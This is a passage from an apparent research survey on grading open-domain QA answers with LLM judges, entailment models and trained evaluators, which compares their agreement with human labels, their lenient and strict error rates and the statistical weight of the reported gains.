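Different models should have less in common. In DAFE, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B grade every answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo grades only those on which they disagree. The final verdict is the one that two judges agree on. This always matches the majority verdict of all three judges, so DAFE only saves calls to the third judge.

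Badshah and Sajjad tested the method on answers from four models to questions from four datasets. Averaging their 16 results gives a kappa with the human majority of 0.75 for Mistral, 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.83 for Llama and 0.90 for the three together. All three judges are now old, and combining them helps only if they make different mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that three newer models, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gave the same verdict on 97.7% of a sample of TriviaQA answers, so a vote among them could change at most 2.3% of any one judge's verdicts.

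Such a vote can also be expensive. Hu and colleagues put the cost of running Claude and Gemini on 200 answers at roughly $150, or about 37 cents per verdict, which is about 15 times what Li and colleagues paid crowdworkers per answer.

### Leniency and agreement in the judges of 2024

Thakur and colleagues had thirteen evaluators, including two string-matching rules, grade nine systems' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. This task should be easy for a judge, since people almost always agree on it. Only GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters had a Scott's pi above 0.8 with the human labels, at 0.87 to 0.88. The human raters' average agreement with their own majority was 0.96.

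To measure leniency, the researchers assume that a judge applies the right criteria with probability $P_c$, and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability $P_+$. A wrong answer then gets credit only if the judge guesses and the guess is "correct", and a right answer loses credit only if the guess is "incorrect":

$$\text{lenient error} = (1 - P_c)\,P_+ \qquad \text{strict error} = (1 - P_c)(1 - P_+)$$

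The last two columns below apply these formulas to the published estimates.

| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Most of the judges are lenient, but the fine-tuned JudgeLM is an exception. $P_+$ alone can be misleading. Llama 3 70B has a slightly higher $P_+$ than Mistral 7B, but it guesses less often and accepts less than half as many wrong answers. A lenient judge can still score systems too low. GPT-4 Turbo scored seven of the nine systems below their human scores because about 70% of the answers were correct, which gave it many more chances to be too strict than too lenient.

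A judge can agree with humans on a high percentage of answers and still give a system an inaccurate score. Each disagreement moves the score by one answer, so the score can be off by as much as the share of answers on which judge and human disagree. At 90% agreement, the error can reach ten points if all the disagreements go the same way, as they nearly do for a very lenient judge. Thakur and colleagues report gaps of more than ten points for judges with over 90% agreement. Agreement that high on a single set of answers would keep the gap below ten points, so the reported agreement is presumably an average over several systems.

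The paper reports that judges with a Scott's pi above 0.8 give scores within about five points of the human scores, but its table contains a larger gap. People accepted 56.5% of the answers from the chat version of Llama 2 13B, while Llama 3.1 70B accepted 64.75%. The two were much closer on the base version, where Llama 3.1 70B accepted 74.25% and people accepted 72.75%. The base version therefore scored about 16 points higher than the chat version when people judged the answers, but less than 10 points higher when Llama 3.1 70B did.

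The judges usually caught wrong names but often overlooked missing details. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong entity, but only 33.9% of underspecified ones. For example, "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" is an underspecified answer to a question about the five Tudor monarchs because it omits the numbers that identify the last three. The human guidelines count such answers as wrong. The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* made the opposite error, rejecting vague answers that people accepted, so a developer can't assume that judges will be consistently too lenient or too strict with such answers.

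Thakur and colleagues also tried four prompts, from a bare request of about 45 tokens to 301 tokens of guidelines with short illustrations. As the prompt grew, the three best judges' agreement with people barely changed, perhaps rising slightly, while the other judges' agreement fell. The researchers suggest that weaker models can't follow many instructions at once. The longest prompt also contradicted itself by requiring a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", and then telling the judge it could write "maybe correct" when in doubt. The second instruction was left over from the guidelines for human raters, and the contradiction may explain some of the weaker judges' trouble.

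### Validation studies from 2026

Current models agree with people more closely on questions of this kind. Hu and colleagues had five doctoral students label 100 TriviaQA answers, and GPT-5-mini's verdict matched the majority label on 99 of them. GPT-4 Turbo's error rates in the table above imply agreement of about 94% or 95%, though on answers from other systems.

With 99 matches in a sample of only 100 answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to almost 100%. All the answers also came from one 3-billion-parameter model, which got about a third of the questions wrong, and many of its errors may have been easy to spot.

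Pan and colleagues set GPT-5.6 Sol a harder task. Their questions have at least two accepted answers because reliable sources disagree. For Mother Teresa's date of birth, for instance, the references are August 26 and August 27, 1910. The judge follows four steps:

1. Work out exactly what the question asks for, such as a date of birth and not of baptism.
2. Check the candidate against each reference in turn, allowing for paraphrases and reasonable rounding.
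3. Note any other value that the candidate clearly endorses and that makes it wrong or ambiguous.
4. Give no credit if there is such a contradiction or if the candidate covers no reference, full credit if it covers all of them, and partial credit otherwise.

The judge's three-way verdicts matched human labels on 90.1% to 93.4% of answers, depending on which of four leading models wrote the answers, and kappa was between 0.82 and 0.88. This agreement is lower than GPT-5-mini's 99%, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is a worse judge, because a third possible verdict gives more room for disagreement and the judge has to check every answer against several references. The labelled answers also seem to be harder than average, since all four models scored 6 to 9 points lower on them than on the full benchmark.

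GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the four models in the same order as the annotators, but it gave each of them full credit slightly too often, by 1.4 points on average. The excess was largest for its own answers, at 2.0 points. This is consistent with a bias in its own favour, but the difference from the other models is too small to prove one.

Studies of this kind vary so much that their results are hard to compare. The human check in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* covered 30 verdicts, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues collected over 3,000 labels. The studies also differ in their questions, the systems that wrote the answers, and whether a verdict has two values or three. A developer with a new kind of question can learn from them that strong judges usually work well, but not how often a judge will be wrong on questions of that kind.

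### Common failures and what helps

Language models are good at recognizing correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues found that their judges corrected most of exact match's errors when an answer was a paraphrase, had a number in a different format, or gave a different level of detail. The judges also accepted many correct answers that were missing from the references, as their prompt allowed. They helped much less when the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

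Letting the judge use its own knowledge is an easy way to deal with missing references, but it replaces the benchmark's errors with the judge's, and the judge's knowledge also goes out of date. Correcting the references is slower but safer. Pan and colleagues used a web-searching model to look for independent support for every reference, had people review the evidence, and discarded any question that failed these checks. Of 8,254 candidate questions, 1,094 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates.

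Hedged wording caused GPT-5-mini's only disagreement with the human labels. The answer was wrong and off-topic but contained "I don't know", so the judge labelled it UNKNOWN, while the annotators labelled it incorrect. With only two labels, this would have counted as agreement. Under Hu and colleagues' NQ-open prompt, the judge checks for a refusal first and compares the answer with the references only if there is none. An answer like "I'm not sure, but I think it was Peking" could therefore be mistaken for a refusal. Reserving UNKNOWN for replies that propose no answer would probably prevent this.

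A judge may also leave some answers ungraded. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3 Pro Preview skipped nearly 30% of the 200 TriviaQA answers because of its provider's safety filters, while GPT-5-mini and Claude skipped only a handful. Researchers need to report skipped answers because the questions a filter blocks are not a random sample.

Some failures are easy to find without human labels, by testing judges on answers whose correct verdict is known in advance. Thakur and colleagues gave their judges a reference copied word for word, the question repeated, and the replies "Yes" and "Sure". Several judges failed on a substantial number of these. Llama 2 70B was among the worst, although it agreed fairly well with people on real answers. The researchers suspect that when a reply has nothing to do with the question, the judge may grade one of the references by mistake.

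When they also shuffled the order of the references, large models mostly kept their verdicts, but small ones often changed them. Llama 2 7B both accepted and rejected "Granite City" as a nickname for Aberdeen, depending on where the matching reference appeared in the list. Running both tests on a new judge takes little effort and can rule out a bad one.

Setting the temperature to 0 and voting over several replies both reduce variation between runs, but a judge that always gives the same verdict can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average score from nine human raters, who agreed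 with one another almost perfectly. Voting would not have helped, because the models' scores hardly varied between runs.

Tiwari's judges also had no reference answers, so they had to know or work out what a good answer was. Both scored answers too high, Llama by 23 points on average and Qwen by 9.5. The missing references probably explain part of this, but the study didn't test the judges with references. It is also weak evidence about current judges or about factual questions in particular, because the judges are small and old, a tiny GPT-2 model wrote all the answers, only a fifth of the questions were factual, and the scores measured overall quality as well as correctness.

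A company that hosts a model can update it without changing its name, which can alter a judge's verdicts even if the prompt stays the same. The company can also withdraw the model. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Wang and colleagues used as their judge, in January 2024, so nobody can now rerun their experiment exactly.

This was one of Kamalloo and colleagues' main reasons for using open models, whose weights researchers can store and run themselves. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses an open model, Qwen3-32B, to grade answers about long records of AI agents' work. Developers who prefer a hosted judge can record its exact version and keep a fixed set of human-labelled answers. If the judge's verdicts on that set change after an update, they need to regrade all the systems before comparing new scores with old ones.

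## Entailment as an evaluator and as an added feature

An LLM judge has to work out what counts as correct and apply that standard in one reply. In an entailment test, the model only has to decide whether one sentence must be true if another is. Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, built an evaluator from two such tests and a fixed rule, with no training on graded answers. When they added the test results to the prompt of a fine-tuned evaluator, it graded better, but by so little that the gain may be due to chance.

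### From an answer to an entailment test

Yao and Barbosa used GPT-3.5 Turbo for every step. A question with one reference answer takes four calls:

1. The model combines the question and the reference into a statement, following two examples in the prompt.
2. It does the same with the question and the candidate.
3. It takes the reference statement as the premise and the candidate statement as the hypothesis, and replies "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".
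4. It repeats the test with the two statements swapped.

One EVOUNA question asks where in the body "fe" (iron) is best absorbed. The reference is "in the duodenum", and GPT-3.5's candidate answer was that iron is best absorbed in the small intestine. Combined with the question, the reference becomes the statement "Fe is best absorbed in the body in the duodenum". The duodenum is the first part of the small intestine, so the reference entails the less specific candidate. The candidate does not entail the reference, because the small intestine has other parts. EVOUNA's annotator marked the candidate correct, although a search for the reference string would have rejected it.

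The two results sort every answer into one of four groups. The last two columns give the number of EVOUNA answers in each.

| Group | Candidate entails reference | Reference entails candidate | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More specific | Yes | No | 514 (3.4%) | 168 (1.7%) |
| Equivalent | Yes | Yes | 10,061 (66.9%) | 7,890 (81.4%) |
| Less specific | No | Yes | 1,000 (6.6%) | 460 (4.7%) |
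| Unrelated or contradictory | No | No | 3,470 (23.1%) | 1,172 (12.1%) |

Yao and Barbosa accept the first three groups and reject the fourth. "Jicheng" would be in the fourth group if the reference were "Peking", so the method can't accept correct answers that the references omit.

Surprisingly few answers count as more specific, given that most of EVOUNA's systems write answers much longer than the references. GPT-3.5 may drop most of the extra material when it writes the statement, or it may apply entailment loosely. Either would make the evaluator less sensitive to padding, which badly misled the prompted judge on Bing Chat's answers.

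The conversion into statements matters because entailment models mostly learn from pairs of complete sentences. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested off-the-shelf entailment models on 1,000 pairs of a correct sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and the bare reference, "Paris". The average similarity score was only 0.27, although the paired answers agree. Pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital city of France, averaged 0.29. Rewriting both answers as statements of the same form should remove much of this problem.

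But the rewriting can also hide a mistake. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) gives the example of a system that answered "Mike Pence" when asked how old the vice president of the United States was. The converter produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which was true at the time and would be entailed by many passages, but contains no age. Such failures seem to be uncommon. The researchers examined 300 errors from their whole pipeline and traced fewer than one in ten to the rewriting steps.

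GPT-3.5's entailment verdicts are imperfect. Yao and Barbosa adapted their prompt from an earlier study, in which GPT-3.5 was right on 86% and 89% of the examples in two standard entailment datasets. But the verdicts were fairly consistent across runs with different random seeds (kappa of 0.87 to 0.92), and the evaluator's overall accuracy hardly changed.

### Agreement with people, without training

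The table shows how often each method agreed with EVOUNA's labels on Natural Questions. Wang and colleagues tried four alternative prompts, and the "best prompting" row uses the one that did best on each system's answers.

| Evaluator | FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Bing Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 89.7% | 84.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 83.9% |
| Best prompting | 93.9% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 80.4% | 85.9% |
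| Entailment, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.5% | 90.2% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Entailment, small models | 88.5% | 85.4% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 84.8% |

Entailment leads best prompting by four points on average, even though achieving the best-prompting figures in practice would require knowing in advance which prompt suits each system. Its advantage is largest on Bing Chat's long answers. It trails only on FiD's short answers, which have little padding to remove.

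However, the two rows come from different models. Wang and colleagues used text-davinci-003, while Yao and Barbosa used gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which OpenAI released about a year later. Both are called GPT-3.5, and Yao and Barbosa present the result as a win over prompt engineering with the same model. They don't report the newer model's accuracy with a direct yes-or-no grading prompt, so the table can't separate the entailment procedure's contribution to the four-point difference from the model's.

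The last row shows how much the choice of model can matter. The procedure was the same, but a compressed 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote the statements and a version of DeBERTa trained on entailment data tested them. Average agreement fell by five points, to less than a point above string matching. On Bing Chat's answers, agreement was slightly below that of string matching.

Accuracy also hides a change in the kind of mistake. The published accuracy and F1 scores, together with the share of each system's answers that people accepted, make it possible to estimate the two error rates across all five systems:

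| Evaluator | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 judge, reasoning first | 11% | 27% | 19% |
| Entailment, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% | 25% | 15% |

Entailment rejects about half as many correct answers as the best single prompt and accepts about as many wrong ones, so it is clearly better. It is also more accurate than string matching, but mainly because nearly three-quarters of EVOUNA's answers are correct. Entailment accepts about a quarter of all wrong answers, so string matching might agree with people more often on a benchmark where most answers are wrong.

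About half of the wrong answers that the evaluator accepts are in the "less specific" group. Leaving that group out lowers average accuracy only from 90.0% to 89.9%, which means that people accepted about half of the answers in it. Yao and Barbosa conclude that it hardly matters whether the group is included, which is true for accuracy but not for the errors. By the same kind of estimate, excluding the group would cut the lenient error to around 15% and raise the strict error to 8% or 9%.

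The group is so mixed because EVOUNA's guidelines accept some vague answers and reject others. "Canada" is an acceptable answer to where a programme about Oak Island was filmed, but if a question requires a state, city or county, the answer has to give it. Entailment shows that an answer is vaguer than the reference, but not whether it is too vague for the question.

When entailment is used to score systems, its lenient and strict errors partly cancel. People accepted 73% of the answers, entailment accepted 77% and string matching accepted 59%. The implied entailment scores also put the five systems in nearly the same order as people did. GPT-4 and Bing Chat are about level at the top, while people scored them one point apart. FiD gains about six points, more than any other system, but stays in fourth place, whereas the prompted judge ranked it first.

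TriviaQA leaves less room for improvement, since string matching already averaged 91.5% agreement there, compared with 94.2% for entailment. People were less likely to accept the more specific answers on TriviaQA than the equivalent ones, probably because a candidate can entail the reference and still contain a false detail, such as the wrong day when the reference gives only the year.

### Entailment as one input among several

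A trained evaluator can also use an entailment result as one of its features. Chen, Choi and Durrett tried this in 2021. Their premise was the passage from which the system took its answer, instead of a reference answer, so their test needs no reference. It checks whether the passage supports the answer, which is what a user would want to know.

Their pipeline extracts an answer from a passage, turns the question and answer into a statement, and rewrites the sentence containing the answer so that it makes sense on its own. For instance, it replaces "The series" with "The series The Good Place". An entailment model then tests whether the rewritten sentence entails the statement. The last step combines two probabilities, the QA model's confidence in its answer and the entailment model's confidence that the passage supports it:

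$$y = \sigma(w_1\,p_{\text{QA}} + w_2\,p_{\text{NLI}})$$

The researchers fitted the two weights on just 100 examples. They then had the system answer only the 20% of questions with the highest combined scores. Its answers averaged 87.1 token F1 over five datasets, compared with 81.6 when the researchers selected questions by the QA model's own confidence.

This is a much larger gain than any that later researchers got from an entailment feature, probably because the starting point was weak. The QA model had learned to find answers, but its confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, especially on the four datasets it hadn't trained on. The entailment model helped by checking the answers. Models trained only on general entailment data did poorly by themselves, and the best results came from adding examples that the researchers had converted from Natural Questions.

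The stricter standard also leads to rejections of correct answers that the passage doesn't fully support. These made up 42 of the 100 TriviaQA errors that the researchers inspected. In one example, the question is who developed the central processing unit, and the annotated answer is John von Neumann, but the passage says only that he distributed a report on the EDVAC, an early computer. The researchers argue that it is better to reject the answer in such cases. Rejection is reasonable for a system that must justify its answers to users, but it counts as a strict error when the task is to score correctness.

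### The Llama 2 experiment

Yao and Barbosa tested the entailment feature on a stronger baseline, a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned to grade answers from the Natural Questions part of EVOUNA. They split this data in half so that no question appeared in both halves. The prompt gave the question, the references and the candidate, and they trained the model to reply "Yes" or "No". In a second version, they added two yes-or-no lines to the prompt, stating whether the references can be inferred from the candidate and whether the candidate can be inferred from the references.

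| Evaluator | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment alone, untrained | 90.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 92.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned with the two entailment lines | 92.6% | 94.8% |

Fine-tuned Llama 2 rejects many wrong answers that untrained entailment accepts, although Yao and Barbosa describe the two as comparable. If people accepted 73% of the answers in the test half, as they did overall, the lenient error falls from about 27% for entailment alone to about 7% for the fine-tuned model. The strict error rises from about 4% to 8%, which is why accuracy differs by only two points. These error rates are rough because they depend on rounded scores, but the direction is clear.

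The gain from the two entailment lines is 0.3 points. The groups in the four-way table add up to 15,045 answers, so the test half has about 7,500, and 0.3 points is some 23 of them. The standard error of an accuracy near 92.5% on a sample of that size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.925 \times 0.075}{7{,}500}} \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3 points, about the same as the gain.

That calculation assumes the two versions graded different answers, but they graded the same ones. The better test uses only the $n$ answers that one version graded correctly and the other graded incorrectly. If neither version is really better, their totals will typically differ by around $\sqrt{n}$. A lead of 23 would be significant at the usual 5% level only if $n$ were below about 140, which is less than 2% of the test answers. Each version made well over 500 errors, so they could easily have differed on more than 140.

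Yao and Barbosa don't report a significance test, the number of such answers, or repeated training runs. Fine-tuning the same model twice with different random seeds can change its accuracy by a few tenths of a point. The effective sample is also smaller than 7,500 because the five answers to each question aren't fully independent. Their statement that the entailment feature improves the fine-tuned model matches the two numbers in their table, but those numbers are weak evidence that the feature would help again.

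### Why the feature adds so little

GPT-3.5 produced the two lines from the question, the references and the candidate, all of which were already in Llama 2's prompt, so the lines contain no new evidence about the answer. They can help only if GPT-3.5 added background knowledge that Llama 2 lacked, such as where the duodenum is, or reasoned better about the same text. This may happen too rarely to affect the average much.

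The entailment feature is also less accurate than the model it is supposed to help. Entailment alone agrees with people on 90.2% of answers and the fine-tuned model on 92.3%, so when the two disagree, the fine-tuned model is right more often. The feature can therefore help only if the model learns which kinds of answer entailment classifies more accurately. The model may already have learned most of what the entailment lines could offer from its thousands of training labels, including how much vagueness EVOUNA's annotators tolerate. The feature might help more with only a few hundred labels, but Yao and Barbosa didn't vary the size of the training set.

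The fine-tuned model had little room to improve. A second human annotator matched EVOUNA's labels on Natural Questions 96.2% of the time on average. If that is a realistic ceiling, the model could gain about four points at most, and adding the entailment feature gained it less than a tenth of that.

Reducing each test to a yes or no may also have lost useful information. "Neutral" and "contradiction" both become "no", although a candidate that contradicts the reference is surely more likely to be wrong than a neutral one. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) instead describes each answer with separate scores for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. Giving Llama 2 all three scores would have been an easy variation to try.

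### A small entailment model against GPT-4o

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, wanted an evaluator that needed little compute and little training. They used an off-the-shelf entailment model, a version of DeBERTa trained on about 885,000 entailment pairs from several sources, and added string matching as the extra feature. They put the question in front of each answer instead of converting the two into a statement. They checked only whether the candidate entails the reference, a test that accepts extra detail but should reject vague answers. This test would fail in the iron example.

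The second signal is a flag $m$ that equals 1 if the reference appears word for word in the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. With $e$ for the probability of entailment, the evaluator computes

$$z = w_1 e + w_2 m, \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

(In the second formula, $e$ is the usual mathematical constant.) The evaluator accepts the candidate if this probability is above 0.5. The printed formula can't be complete, because both signals are zero or positive. With positive weights, $z$ would never be negative, and the evaluator would reject only an answer that scored exactly zero on both signals. The actual program presumably also has a negative constant. Balamurali and Cheng fitted the weights on a separate set of 5,000 HotpotQA questions, but they don't explain who or what labelled the answers.

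DIVER-QA, a set of 3,000 graded answers, was built to test the method. It has 120 questions from each of five datasets, which cover Wikipedia passages, adversarial reading comprehension, medicine, multi-step questions and trivia. Five language models, ranging from the small Phi-3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered every question. Three annotators graded each answer by whether it matched the reference, and the majority grade became its reference-based label. The annotators came from a pool of three computer science graduate students and two high-school students. Pairs of annotators usually agreed on more than 95% of answers, and on at least 88% for every combination of model and dataset.

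The error rates below are calculated from the published scores, which imply that people accepted about 73% of the answers.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | MCC | Strict error | Lenient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 82.3% | 0.555 | 12% | 32% |
| Entailment alone | 83.6% | 0.654 | 19% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 0.641 | 18% | 13% |
| Entailment with string matching | 84.5% | 0.660 | 17% | 12% |

Entailment alone made one more error than GPT-4o in 3,000 answers, despite using a model with only a few hundred million parameters. BEM has nearly the same accuracy as the others, but it accepts about a third of the wrong answers, so its MCC is much lower. This is consistent with its record on long answers from language models.

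The string-matching flag raised accuracy by 0.9 points, or 28 answers. It reduced the strict error by about two points and increased the lenient error by about the same amount, so the balanced error stayed at 14%. The combined evaluator accepted more answers but was not much better at telling right from wrong. Some of this change may have come from the regression moving the cutoff rather than from the flag. A regression on the entailment score alone would have tested this, but Balamurali and Cheng compared the combined evaluator with an entailment model at a fixed cutoff of 0.5.

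The lead over GPT-4o is also 0.9 points, but GPT-4o had to reply with a single 1 or 0, without any reasoning. Under the same restriction, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 56% and an MCC of almost zero, while accepting every answer would have given an accuracy of 73%. Balamurali and Cheng attribute Llama's failure to the restriction and think GPT-4o was unaffected. But GPT-4o may have been affected too, since it disagreed with the majority label on one answer in six, while pairs of people usually agreed on at least 95% of answers. These results suggest that a small entailment model can match a 2024 LLM that has to answer in one character, but they provide little evidence about current judges that can reason first.

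The abstract gives an accuracy of 89.9% and describes the method as matching GPT-4o at that level. That number doesn't appear in the main results, where the method scores 84.5%, with a range of 82.7% to 86.5% across the five answering models. The figures in the table are the ones to use.

Averages also hide large differences between datasets. The four evaluators in the table scored above 90% on SQuAD but only 65% to 74% on the medical questions. BEM did especially well on SQuAD, with an F1 of 0.985, as expected given that it was trained on SQuAD answers. On answers from Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o was more accurate than entailment alone (84.7% versus 81.3%).

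### Using entailment to give partial credit

People accepted only about half of the less specific answers, so a score between 0 and 1 may suit these answers better than a verdict of correct or incorrect. Yao and Barbosa tried to measure how far each answer is from the reference. GPT-3.5 lists the steps that lead from the reference to the answer and marks each step that uses outside information or an assumption. A program then subtracts points.

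For the Oak Island question, suppose the candidate is "Nova Scotia, Canada". The list has three steps: the programme is filmed on Oak Island, Oak Island is in Nova Scotia, and so the programme is filmed in Nova Scotia. The second step uses outside information. Each step deducts 10 points, each piece of outside information deducts 3, and each assumption deducts 5, so the score is $-(3 \times 10) - 3 = -33$. A candidate that needed more steps or a doubtful assumption would score lower.

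Yao and Barbosa compared these scores with human labels using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.78 for token F1 and 0.88 when GPT-3.5 simply rated the answer from 1 to 5. So most of the improvement over token F1 comes from using a language model, and writing out the steps adds a smaller amount. The exact points hardly matter, since three formulas and a version in which GPT-3.5 rated the difficulty of the inference all had AUCs within 0.0002 of one another.

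The most detailed recent test of entailment scores is by Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, who use small models throughout. One writes the statements and another gives probabilities for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. For a premise $a$ and a hypothesis $b$, they define

$$D(a \to b) = P_{\text{entailment}}(a \to b) + 0.3\,P_{\text{neutral}}(a \to b)$$

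and combine the two directions for the reference statement $r$ and the candidate statement $c$:

$$\text{CAP} = 0.85\,D(r \to c) + 0.15\,D(c \to r)$$

An equivalent answer gets 1 if the entailment model is certain of it, and a contradiction gets 0. The less specific answer about iron would get $0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.3$, or 0.895. If the reference were "the small intestine" and the answer were "the duodenum", the answer would be more specific than the reference and would get $0.85 \times 0.3 + 0.15 \times 1$, or 0.405.

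These weights conflict with Yotkova and colleagues' own ranking of answers. They define eight classes, in which a correct answer with accurate extra detail ranks above a partial answer. A confident entailment model will reverse that order under these weights. A correct answer that differs entirely from the reference, such as three other cities when the question asks for any three in Europe, belongs in their top tier but would score about 0.3.

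The researchers chose the weights that gave the best overall ranking on 1,000 held-out examples. These weights favour the test of whether the reference entails the candidate, which is sensible because an answer with a false addition still passes the reverse test. A high weight on the reverse test would therefore reward invented details. But a reference that doesn't mention a detail can't show whether it is true, and CAP scored answers with accurate additions above those with false ones in only 69% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

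On the full test set of 7,827 answers, CAP correctly ordered 77.7% of pairs from different classes, compared with 61.1% for the best alternative, a trained translation metric called COMET, and 56.2% for BERTScore. The main comparison includes neither BEM nor an LLM judge, so it shows that entailment beats general similarity measures but not that it beats other ways of grading. Language models helped write and label the answers. People relabelled 1,638 of them and agreed reasonably well with the automatic labels (kappa = 0.78).

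A simpler rule is enough for some tasks. *BALAR* (2026), which grades free-form solutions to reasoning puzzles, accepts an answer if there is entailment in at least one direction and contradiction in neither. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model does the tests. The ban on contradictions slightly refines Yao and Barbosa's rule and would catch cases where the model's two verdicts conflict.

Feng and colleagues' LLM judge fills in a form that uses a similar set of relations. It marks the candidate as equivalent to the reference, more specific, coarser, partial or different. The first two normally get full credit. For the others, a short note compiled from Wikipedia determines the credit if it shows whether the candidate is correct. Otherwise, a coarser answer gets 0.85 and a partial one 0.6. The judge also looks for false statements about the thing asked, which cut the score to a quarter even when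 the candidate matches the reference. It may therefore catch an invented date that entails the right year. The final score is 90% this result and 10% the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

The scores for coarser and partial answers are deliberately close together. When Feng and colleagues ran earlier versions of their graders twice on the same answers, these two categories were among the least repeatable outputs, while the judge's decisions between correct and incorrect were far more stable. If the judge switches between the two categories but keeps the same probability estimate, the final score changes by only 0.225. Under a rule that accepts coarser answers and rejects partial ones, the same switch would change the grade from correct to incorrect.

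## Comparisons of trained and prompted evaluators on the same answers

Several studies compare trained and prompted evaluators directly, by having both grade the same answers and checking their verdicts against the same labels.

### BEM and an InstructGPT judge in 2023

Kamalloo and colleagues collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems to their 301 NQ-open questions and labelled them for factual correctness. BEM and InstructGPT, the latter with a short zero-shot prompt, both graded the same answers. The table gives the share of answers each accepted for four of the systems.

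| System | Human graders | BEM | InstructGPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 58.8% | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| FiD-KD | 73.1% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| InstructGPT, with example answers | 75.8% | 59.5% | 67.8% |
| InstructGPT, without examples | 71.4% | 63.5% | 77.1% |
| Average difference from humans, all 12 systems | – | −7.6 points | −2.9 points |

The judge's average error is small partly because its errors in opposite directions cancel out. It scored 11 systems too low, by 3.6 points on average, and the other one 5.7 points too high. Its ranking of the systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the human graders' ranking, compared with 0.70 for BEM's. That difference amounts to one or two of the 66 pairs of systems.

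Both evaluators ranked the two versions of InstructGPT in the wrong order. People scored the version with examples 4 points higher than the one without, but BEM scored it 4 points lower and the judge 9 points lower. The version without examples writes long statements, which give it more chances to include false information. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, it named Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976, and added convincing detail.

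People rejected 86 of that version's answers, and 47 of these contained claims that the researchers couldn't trace to a source. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, and BEM, the trained classifier, accepted 18. GPT-4, a newer model given the same prompt as InstructGPT, accepted only 9.

InstructGPT was also grading its own answers here, but a bias toward its own writing can't fully explain its leniency, since it scored the other version of itself 8 points too low.

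### A larger comparison in 2026

Feng and colleagues ran a much more careful test with a current LLM. They drew 998 answers from EVOUNA, one per question, in nearly equal numbers for each combination of dataset, system and EVOUNA label. Eight existing evaluators and FactForm, the researchers' own form-filling judge, scored all the answers before people labeled any of them. The researchers had also fixed the analysis and the criteria for success before the labeling began.

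Two annotators labelled 400 answers, looking up the facts without seeing the references, and a third settled disagreements. The sample included all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with any of three LLM judges, plus 233 drawn at random from the rest. Weights corrected for the over-representation of disputed answers. Of the 400 answers, 272 were correct, 112 were incorrect, and 16 were refusals or impossible to decide.

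Based on these labels, an estimated 30% or so of EVOUNA's "incorrect" labels and about 4% of its "correct" ones are factually wrong (144 of 477 and 23 of 521 after weighting). For instance, the annotators accepted "Melbourne" as an answer to where in Australia Dame Edna Everage comes from, while EVOUNA's reference answers all name Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne.

The annotators were unpaid colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers. One was stricter, giving 113 "incorrect" labels compared with the other's 88. This doesn't affect the main result, because FactForm still had a lower balanced error than the best LLM judge whichever annotator the researchers sided with on every disagreement.

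| Evaluator | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
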